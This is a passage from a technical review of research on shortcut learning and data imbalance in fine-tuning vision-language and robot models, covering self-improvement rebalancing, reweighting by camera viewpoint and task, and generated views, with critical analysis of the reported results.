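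SCALe beat ordinary SFT in all six combinations of three models and two test sets, by 0.15 to 2.4 points. This consistency is some evidence of a real benefit, but part of the gain comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Perek and colleagues count the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer, so the model gets more training in when to stop reasoning. With LLaVA-NeXT on ScienceQA, the share of outputs without a marked answer fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. If all of those outputs were counted as wrong, accuracy among the finished outputs rose from 84.2% to 85.0%, which is a third of the overall gain. On IconQA, by the same calculation, accuracy among finished outputs fell from 69.2% to 68.5%, although overall accuracy rose.

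SCALe also scored higher than ordinary SFT followed by GRPO in five of the six comparisons and took about a seventh of the training time. The exception was Qwen on IconQA, where GRPO led by 2.4 points. Neither ScienceQA nor IconQA separates perception errors from reasoning errors, so the results cannot show whether giving the extra weight to a transcription would have worked better than giving it to the answer.

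### Models that train on their own correct answers

A skew towards easy questions can also arise during training. In self-improvement, a model answers each training question several times, and developers fine-tune it on the correct answers to produce the next version. If the model gets one question right 15 times out of 16 and another only once, the first supplies 15 training examples and the second supplies one. The procedure therefore weights each question by how often the model already answers it correctly.

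In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on about 8,000 mathematics questions with pictures, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. The easiest level made up 51.1% of the model's correct answers, but the hardest made up only 1.5%. Over five rounds of self-improvement, this skew grew, and the model's answers to the hardest questions became 56.5% shorter. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled. With sixteen attempts per question instead of four, accuracy was 3.9 points higher after the first round but 0.4 points lower after the fifth.

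The researchers tried four remedies. *Clipping* keeps at most four correct answers per question. *Padding* repeats correct answers so that every question with at least one has the same number. *Adaptive resampling* gives a question one extra attempt for every failure. *Guided resampling* starts new attempts from intermediate steps of a correct solution. The table shows average accuracy on three test sets after the last round, with 8 or 16 attempts per question.

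| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-improvement | 41.0% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Clipping | 41.8% | 42.4% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Padding | 42.8% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive resampling | 42.5% | 42.0% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Guided resampling | 42.3% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 50.0% |

According to the abstract, the methods gain 3.86 points on average. That figure matches the average gain of the *best* method in each column on one test set, the one drawn from the same source as the training questions. Over all three test sets, the best method in each column gained 2.3 points on average, and the average over all four methods was 1.1. Padding helped in every column and needs no new attempts, so it is a reasonable first choice.

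Removing the questions that Qwen always got right, instead of limiting their number, did not improve results. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that easy examples do little harm in SFT. Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen on the hardest questions with and without the pictures. Its scores were about equal before training, but after self-improvement with padding, it scored 18.8 points higher with the pictures.

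Padding and clipping don't help with questions the model never answers correctly. In *Learn to Think*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B try each question in Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, ten times. It failed every attempt on more than 40% of them. Their method, VISTA, tries to salvage wrong solutions by keeping the part before the first likely mistake. To find that mistake, the researchers show the model its own solution again, with the picture and the question in the opposite order, and look for the first token that is no longer among the model's five most likely choices. They replace that token with the model's new first choice and have the model continue from there three times.

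VISTA also removes some correct solutions. A model can reach the right answer with reasoning that describes things absent from the picture, much as a shortcut can earn full reward. To detect this, Zhong and colleagues measure what share of the model's attention goes to the picture:

S = A_picture / (A_system + A_picture + A_question),

where each A is the attention that a middle layer gives to that part of the input while the model writes its solution. They discard solutions whose share is more than half a standard deviation below the average for the same question.

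After three rounds on two sets of medical questions and Geometry3K, the 3B model averaged 65.9%. The published gain of 13.66 points is relative to a model fine-tuned on one correct answer per question. Ordinary self-improvement reached 62.6%, so the two additions raised the average by about 3 points. They helped most on Geometry3K, where they raised accuracy from 32.3% to 37.3%. Applying GRPO after one round of each method removed most of the advantage, with averages of 65.8% with the additions and 65.0% without them.

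Attention shares do not directly measure how much the picture affects an answer, as with the driving models that Song and colleagues examined. But the score is still useful, because training on the lowest-scoring solutions made the model much worse than training on randomly chosen correct ones.

### Rare answers and the amount of fine-tuning

Giving rare answers more weight carries over to VLMs most easily when the answers are short labels. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that Qwen2.5-VL often replaced rare emotions in videos with common ones, such as disappointment with sadness. After they fine-tuned it on about 1,500 videos, with all 11 emotions equally common, it recognised the rare emotions better and spread its answers more evenly. They show this in charts of which emotions it confused, but give no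 overall score. The natural comparison would be an unbalanced sample of the same size, since any training on emotion videos might help.

Reweighting may not be enough if fine-tuning changes too much of the model. In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, using logit adjustment to correct for class frequency. Training all the parameters raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 73.6% when they trained only a new classifier on fixed features. On Places-LT, a similarly imbalanced set of scene images, the figures were 46.6% and 48.4%. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), an earlier version of this work, reports the same pattern.

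The likely reason is that logit adjustment relies on a class's training and test images having similar features. With full fine-tuning, the network fits the few training images of a rare class so closely that new images of that class no longer resemble them in feature space. Training only 0.1% to 2% of the parameters avoided most of this distortion and gave the best results. The experiments concern classifiers and rare classes, so they are only indirect evidence about VLMs and rare viewpoints, but they suggest that giving a few images a large weight is safer when most of the model stays fixed.

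Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) addressed shortcuts in CLIP more directly in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. They added terms to the contrastive loss instead of reweighting examples. One term pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes different classes apart. Another does this for groups defined by class and background, so it separates waterbirds on water both from waterbirds on land and from landbirds. Another version does this with text descriptions of the groups and needs no background label for each image. The researchers trained only the layers that map image and text features into a common space. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for one version of CLIP and 32 points higher for another, at the same average accuracy.

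To find unknown cues, they ran an object detector on the images and compared the model's accuracy with and without each detected object. For example, CLIP recognised baby pacifiers less well when no baby was in the picture. A person then decided whether the object was a legitimate part of the class. This search would miss a camera angle, because the detector finds only objects. Someone who suspected the angle could still label it or describe it in words.

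### Weights for viewpoint and task

None of these studies weights examples by camera viewpoint, or by viewpoint and task together. The closest work on driving data is the sampling by Song and colleagues, who grouped examples by traffic scenario. The effect of viewpoint weights therefore has to be inferred from the arithmetic of weighting and from results on other cues.

Balancing the viewpoints alone could make the camera a more useful shortcut. Suppose that 900 questions come from a front camera, with "yes" right for 90% of them, and 100 from a side camera, with "no" right for 90%. Always answering "yes" is right 82% of the time, and answering according to the camera is right 90% of the time, an advantage of 8 points. If each side-camera question gets nine times the weight, both cameras count equally. The weighted accuracy of always answering "yes" is then 50%, while that of answering according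 to the camera is still 90%, so the advantage grows to 40 points.

The weights therefore have to balance the four combinations of camera and answer, which have 810, 90, 10 and 90 questions here. The ten questions in the smallest combination then get a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 130.

The correlation between camera and answer may also vary by type of question, with the same camera correlated with "yes" in one task and "no" in another. These correlations can cancel out across the whole dataset, but a model can still use each one as a shortcut within its task. Balancing camera and answer separately for each task would remove both correlations, but it splits the rare examples into even smaller groups.

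Token weights cannot replace example weights. Extra weight on the final answer multiplies the loss equally for examples that fit the shortcut and examples that conflict with it, so the shortcut keeps its advantage. Differences in answer length can also distort the example weights. If the side-camera questions have shorter answers than the others, averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch gives those questions less than their intended share of the loss, so the loss should be averaged within each example first.

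How much reweighting can help depends on the training method. In SFT with given answers, an example that conflicts with the shortcut always produces a loss that a weight can increase. In GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and in self-improvement, a model that already follows the shortcut may fail every attempt at such an example, which leaves almost no training signal to increase. Weights for rare viewpoints should therefore be more useful in SFT with given answers than in training that depends on the model's own successes.

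## Adding the missing combinations of viewpoint and task

If a pairing of camera and task has no training examples, reweighting can't help, and developers have to add examples. Recording them is expensive, so developers often generate them from existing images or write new questions about views they already have. Xing and colleagues tried recording and generating examples with the robot arm from the first section. They also worked out how strongly camera and task are linked in a collection of separately recorded datasets.

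### Collections made of separate pieces

Robot models such as π0 learn partly from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million recordings from many projects, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues gave three models trained on OXE the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. That task comes from one project's recordings, but all three models consistently tried to pick up a Coke, a task found only in a different project's recordings. The models presumably relied more on the simulated scene than on the instruction.

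To measure the diversity of each of 27 sub-datasets, the researchers turned the first image of every recording into a list of features and compared random pairs:

S = 1 / E[e^(−t d²)],

where d is the distance between two images' features and E is the average over pairs. A larger t means that only very similar images count as similar. S is 1 if all the images are identical, and it grows as they differ more. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude below ordinary image collections.

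Comparing images from different sub-datasets in the same way measures fragmentation. The sub-datasets formed clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset, though this count may miss shared tasks that two projects worded differently.

### How two subsets tie the viewpoint to the task

Let *u* be the position of the object that the arm should lift, and *v* the viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a quantity with one possible value, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. Xing and colleagues normalise it to lie between 0 and 1:

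Ī = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)].

Suppose that two equally large subsets have no viewpoints or positions in common, and that viewpoint and position are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which subset a demonstration belongs to and nothing more about the position, so I is exactly 1 bit. The overall entropy of *u* is the average of its entropies within the two subsets, plus 1 bit for the choice of subset, and the same holds for *v*. Substituting these values gives

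Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the subsets. With one viewpoint and one position per subset, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally likely values of each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

More variety lowers the normalised value, but the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the position. With one position per subset, a model that uses only the viewpoint can predict the position every time, compared with half the time by guessing. With four per subset, it can do so a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth by guessing. The viewpoint doubles accuracy in both cases, but with four positions per subset it leaves most of the answer undetermined. The model has to use the instruction or locate the object to choose among the four, and once it can do that, it has less use for the viewpoint.

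Shared viewpoints weaken the link further because they reduce the mutual information itself. Suppose each subset has one position and two equally common viewpoints. If all four viewpoints are different, Ī is 4/6, or 0.67. If the subsets share one viewpoint, half of all demonstrations come from it, and in those demonstrations the viewpoint gives no information about the position. The mutual information I drops to half a bit, and Ī drops to 0.4.

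For the general case, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

Ī ≤ (4 − O) / (C + 4 − O).

Here O measures the overlap between the two subsets. It is the sum, over both subsets, of the share of demonstrations whose viewpoint also occurs in the other subset and the share whose position does. With complete overlap, all four shares are 1, so O is 4 and the bound is 0.

The proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both subsets. Suppose both subsets contain the same two cameras and two positions. In the first subset, 90% of the demonstrations use the left camera and, independently, 90% use the first position. In the second, both figures are 10%. The bound is 0, but 82% of the left-camera demonstrations still use the first position, and the true Ī is 0.32. A shared viewpoint therefore helps less if it stays rare in one of the subsets.

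### Controlled tests in simulation

The researchers tested these ideas on ten tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator. In every task the arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting place differed between tasks. The demonstrations, 200 per task, paired one set of starting places with one range of camera angles and another set with a second range. The researchers swapped these pairings for the test. They also varied the width of the ranges, the distance between them and the number of starting places per range, from one to five.

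The experiments tested π0 and two models trained from scratch, MiniVLA, which takes images and instructions, and Diffusion Policy, which takes only images. With wider ranges, or ranges closer together, all three models went from never succeeding on the swapped pairings to sometimes succeeding. More starting places helped π0 and MiniVLA but not Diffusion Policy, probably because it received no instruction. The arm generally stopped doing the wrong task before it began to succeed at the right one.

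Xing and colleagues chose the ranges to capture this change in behaviour, so the effect could be smaller or larger elsewhere. A wider range also brings a task's training views closer to its test views, which might help even if viewpoint and task were just as strongly linked. The category-viewpoint experiments by Madan and colleagues similarly did not separate the effect of coverage from that of correlation.

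Another LIBERO experiment shows that variety can also do harm. The researchers gave each task its own viewpoint, which increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, and MiniVLA's success rate on new pairings fell to zero. If each of the two original viewpoints was paired with five tasks, C was 2 log₂ 5 = 4.64 and Ī was 0.46. With ten viewpoints, the viewpoint alone was enough to identify the task, so Ī was 1.

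### A third task and generated views

The original training data for the real robot arm paired the tissue bag with the left camera and the snack bag with the right one. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, recorded from both cameras. In a separate experiment, they used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene, to turn every left-camera image into a right-camera view and vice versa.

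| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With the third task | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 0.55 |

When the third task made up half of each camera's demonstrations, Ī fell from 1 to 0.4, but the camera still perfectly predicted which of the two bags to lift. The rule "follow the instruction if it mentions paper, and otherwise follow the camera" fitted every demonstration. The arm seems not to have learned this rule, perhaps because following the instruction every time is simpler. It handled both swapped pairings much better, although the training set still contained neither, so developers may not have to record every missing combination.

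The experiment ran only ten trials for each of the two swapped pairings. Twenty trials are enough to distinguish a success rate of 0.2 from 0.75, barely enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.55, and too few to rank the two remedies. The third task also enlarged the training set, and the paper reports no comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairings.

Generated views may introduce a new shortcut, because generated images usually have small flaws. Here, real left-camera images were paired with the tissue bag and generated ones with the snack bag, and the pairing was reversed for the right camera. Neither the viewpoint nor the flaws alone predicted the task, but together they predicted it perfectly. On real images, a model that used this combined cue would behave exactly like one that relied on viewpoint alone.

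The shortcut score may still have fallen because a rule that combines two cues is usually harder to learn than a rule based on one. Passing the original images through the generator too, without changing their viewpoint, would give all the images similar artefacts and largely remove the cue. Xing and colleagues mention such artefacts as a concern for larger datasets but did not test whether models in this arm relied on them.

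They also tried swapping the objects. A banana always appeared on the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon on the right camera without one. A program cut out the object, filled in the background and pasted the other object in its place. It then put the original object back elsewhere, so the arm had to choose between the two. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. In a simulated version with other tasks, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the simulated arm still relied heavily on the scene.

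Generating new views is easier for robot demonstrations than for questions about pictures, because a new viewpoint can change the right answer to a question. A developer would have to work out the answer again for every generated view.

### Many views of the same object

An older approach trains an image encoder to give an object similar features from every side. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a dataset of 4.6 million image-text pairs. The researchers rendered 24,495 virtual objects from 100 random angles each and added frames from videos of real objects. A VLM wrote the captions, but it often named the wrong object when the angle was unusual, so they put the correct category in its prompt.

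They fine-tuned CLIP and similar models with two losses:

L = L_match + λ L_view.

The first is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with captions. For the second, the method computes a weighted average of the features of all the views of an object, finds the five views farthest from that average and pulls them closer to it. Adjusting only these outliers saves computation and should distort the features less than pulling every view together. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

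Average accuracy on four viewpoint tests rose by 8.9 to 10.2 points across three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The table gives some results for the middle size.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects from unusual angles (ImageNet-V+) | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| Photographs of objects in unusual poses (OOD-CV-Pose) | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 77.0% | 69.0% |
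| Artistic images (ImageNet-R) | 64.9% | 57.0% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 56.0% | 50.5% |

Ruan and colleagues say the method preserves the models' original performance, but the last three rows show considerable losses. The averages obscure these losses because scores on other tests rose. The benefit was twice as large on rendered objects as on photographs. The ImageNet-V+ test and some of the rendered training objects came from the same earlier project, so the model may have gained partly from familiarity with that kind of image.

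The contrast was sharper when the researchers put a retrained encoder into LLaVA-7B and checked whether the model's captions named the object. By the strictest score, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4% on ImageNet-V+ but only from 46.4% to 46.5% on the photographs.

### Supervised fine-tuning on changes of viewpoint

In *STAR-R1*, a model fine-tuned with SFT on image pairs from one camera lost most of its accuracy when the camera moved. *Actial* (Zhan, Huang et al., 2025) used SFT on questions about the camera's movement, with very different results. Its dataset, Viewpoint-100K, contains 100,000 pairs of photographs, each showing the same object from directions 20 to 100 degrees apart. The questions ask whether the camera moved left or right, from its own perspective or the object's, and which way it turned. The answers come from the known camera positions.

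The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A tenth of the training mix was written reasoning based on a template. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, on SAT, the dataset of simulated apartments. On 1,000 new questions of the Viewpoint-100K type, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 92.2% after SFT, then fell to 81.4% after RL. People scored about 98%. The next table shows results on parts of three other benchmarks and includes a version of the model trained with RL alone.

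| Test | Before | SFT | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, several views | 53.3% | 99.2% | 55.6% | 99.2% |
| CV-Bench, depth | 69.1% | 83.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| CV-Bench, distance | 79.6% | 59.0% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| CV-Bench, average | 71.2% | 73.1% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 39.3% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| 3DSRBench, average | 45.8% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 47.7% |

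These results are evidence against the idea that SFT itself makes models depend on viewpoint. SFT taught the model to compare views when the training data required it, and the skill carried over to BLINK, whose multi-view questions closely resemble those in Viewpoint-100K. When Zhan and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Viewpoint-100K, the model moved far from its starting point, and they judged the method inadequate for these questions. They do not report the accuracy of that run, so the results do not allow a full comparison of SFT and RL.

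Zhan and colleagues conclude that SFT made the model rely less on flat image cues, such as which way an object shifted in the picture, and more on the scene's three-dimensional structure. The improved accuracy is consistent with this explanation but does not measure how much the model uses either cue. The starting score of 12.9% is well below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A misleading flat cue could explain this, but so could often choosing "no movement", which is never right because the two directions always differ. A more direct test would compare accuracy on pairs where a flat cue leads to the right answer with accuracy on pairs where it leads to the wrong one.

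The dataset also lacks pairs in which the camera moves left and turns left, because a camera that moves left while staying pointed at an object has to turn right. The three kinds of question therefore depend on nearly the same information, and a model that works out one answer could derive the others from the wording. Adding the missing pairs would test whether the model can judge movement and rotation separately.

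The viewpoint training had mixed effects on other tasks. SFT raised accuracy on depth questions by 14 points, although Viewpoint-100K contains no depth questions, but lowered accuracy on distance questions by 21 points. RL alone produced nearly all of the final average gain on CV-Bench and 3DSRBench. Training on the viewpoint questions thus made a large difference mainly on similar questions.

### Questions about how views relate

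*Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of questions. Its dataset, XVR, has about 100,000 questions averaging 4.3 images each, drawn from 18,000 scenes and 70,000 robot recordings. Some questions ask which marked points in different pictures are the same point in space. Others ask which picture is inconsistent or which camera took a picture. The answers come from camera positions and recorded metadata.

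Fine-tuning on XVR raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 36.8% to 68.1% on 1,866 new questions of the same eight types. GPT-5 scored 61.7% on these questions, and people scored 83.9%. Some of the test images came from sources absent from the training set. On parts of two outside benchmarks, including MindCube, accuracy rose by at most 7.6 points, and it improved little on questions about a moving camera.

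Accuracy fell on only one of the eight types, which asks for the picture taken at a different time. Jeong and colleagues attribute the drop, from 45.3% to 41.2%, to the dataset's emphasis on pictures taken at the same time. The drop could also be chance, since the percentages fit a difference of only seven right answers out of 170 (77 versus 70).

Models trained on Viewpoint-100K or XVR improved most on the kind of question used in training. Zhan and colleagues' model gained 79 points on its own test after SFT, but only 1.9 points on 3DSRBench after both training stages. The larger gains may come partly from learning the question format, as with the template questions in *OmniSpatial*.

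Jeong and colleagues' robot experiment is better evidence of a broader benefit because the output was movement instead of a multiple-choice answer. They built robot models on Qwen3-VL-2B, with and without XVR training, and ran them in a simulated kitchen.

| Task | Without XVR | With XVR |
|---|---|---|
| Press the coffee machine's button | 83.1% | 89.3% |
| Turn off the microwave | 45.7% | 72.7% |
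| Move an object from cabinet to counter | 31.1% | 38.8% |

The microwave's controls are visible from the side cameras but hidden from the camera on the arm's wrist, so this task should benefit most from relating views. However, half of XVR's questions use robot recordings, and the paper does not compare XVR with another dataset of robot images. Part of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with such images.

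### Generating rare content

Skewed tasks and answers make some objects, words and question types rare, as well as some views. *From Head to Tail* (2025) looked for these rare items in the 665,000 instructions used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 by counting words, objects, pairs of objects that appear together, and question words. Its method discards examples dominated by common items, then generates images similar to those with rare items. Other models caption these images and turn the captions into conversations.

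Discarding about 83,000 examples raised average accuracy on eleven tests from 59.8% to 60.6%. Replacing them with synthetic ones raised it to 61.1%, so more than half of the gain came from removing data. Adding more synthetic examples to the full original set did not always produce a larger gain. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, 50,000 extra examples raised accuracy from 53.2% to 57.3%, but 100,000 raised it only to 54.5%.

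Synthetic text can also damage the form of a model's answers. In one variant, a language model rewrote conversations to include rare words, and the image-captioning score fell from 74.9 to 0.6. The same version did slightly better than the original on questions about whether an object was present, so it could probably still recognise objects but no longer wrote captions in the expected form.

This approach depends on another model already being able to generate or caption the rare content. This is especially a problem for rare viewpoints, because the image generator and the captioning model may have learned from the same skewed set of photographs. The captions in *Omniview-Tuning* had this problem, but the correct category names were available to fix them.

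### Combining text and images in one example

A training set can include plenty of text and images without teaching a model to weigh one against the other. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether models would point out a conflict between two pieces of evidence. Models did so about 90% of the time when both pieces were of the same kind, but in as few as 3% of cases when they were of different kinds, such as an image and a text.

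They attribute this to attention, whose weights come from a score for each token and always add up to 1. Suppose that text tokens score 2 points higher than equally relevant image tokens. If the input contains only text, adding 2 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If it contains equal numbers of text and image tokens, the text gets

e² / (e² + 1) = 88%

of the attention. Training on each kind of input separately therefore does little to correct the difference. When the researchers raised the scores of the image tokens directly, the models detected 18 percentage points more conflicts, so the imbalance does affect their answers.

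The training method puts an unrelated text instruction and a question about an image into the same example and asks the model to respond to both. With Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the imbalance by 34% and doubled the rate of conflict detection compared with training on the same material in separate examples. Accuracy on four other question sets rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points. The new examples contained no deliberate conflicts, so the improved detection did not come from practice on such conflicts.

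The same idea might help a driving model that relies too much on the front camera. One example could combine questions about different cameras. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the model could answer two separate questions without combining evidence from both views.

### The number of combinations

Filling every gap quickly becomes impractical because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. Six cameras, ten types of question and four answers make 240 combinations. Adding day and night and five kinds of weather makes 2,400. At 20 examples per combination, the dataset would need 48,000 examples, even if nothing else varied.

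Five factors with five values each have 3,125 possible combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones are enough to include every *pair* of values from two different factors equally often. Any two factors are then independent, so no single cue predicts another factor. Two cues together can still predict a third factor, as viewpoint and image flaws did in the generated robot data, so this design removes the simplest shortcuts but not all of them.

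Xing and colleagues consider it unrealistic to cover all factors. They recommend fixing those that are less important or hard to vary, and systematically varying the rest. They point to the robot models π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, whose developers largely avoided OXE and collected more controlled data. Fixing the camera prevents the model from using viewpoint as a shortcut, but the training data then contains no other viewpoints, so this works only if the camera stays in the same place when the robot is in use.
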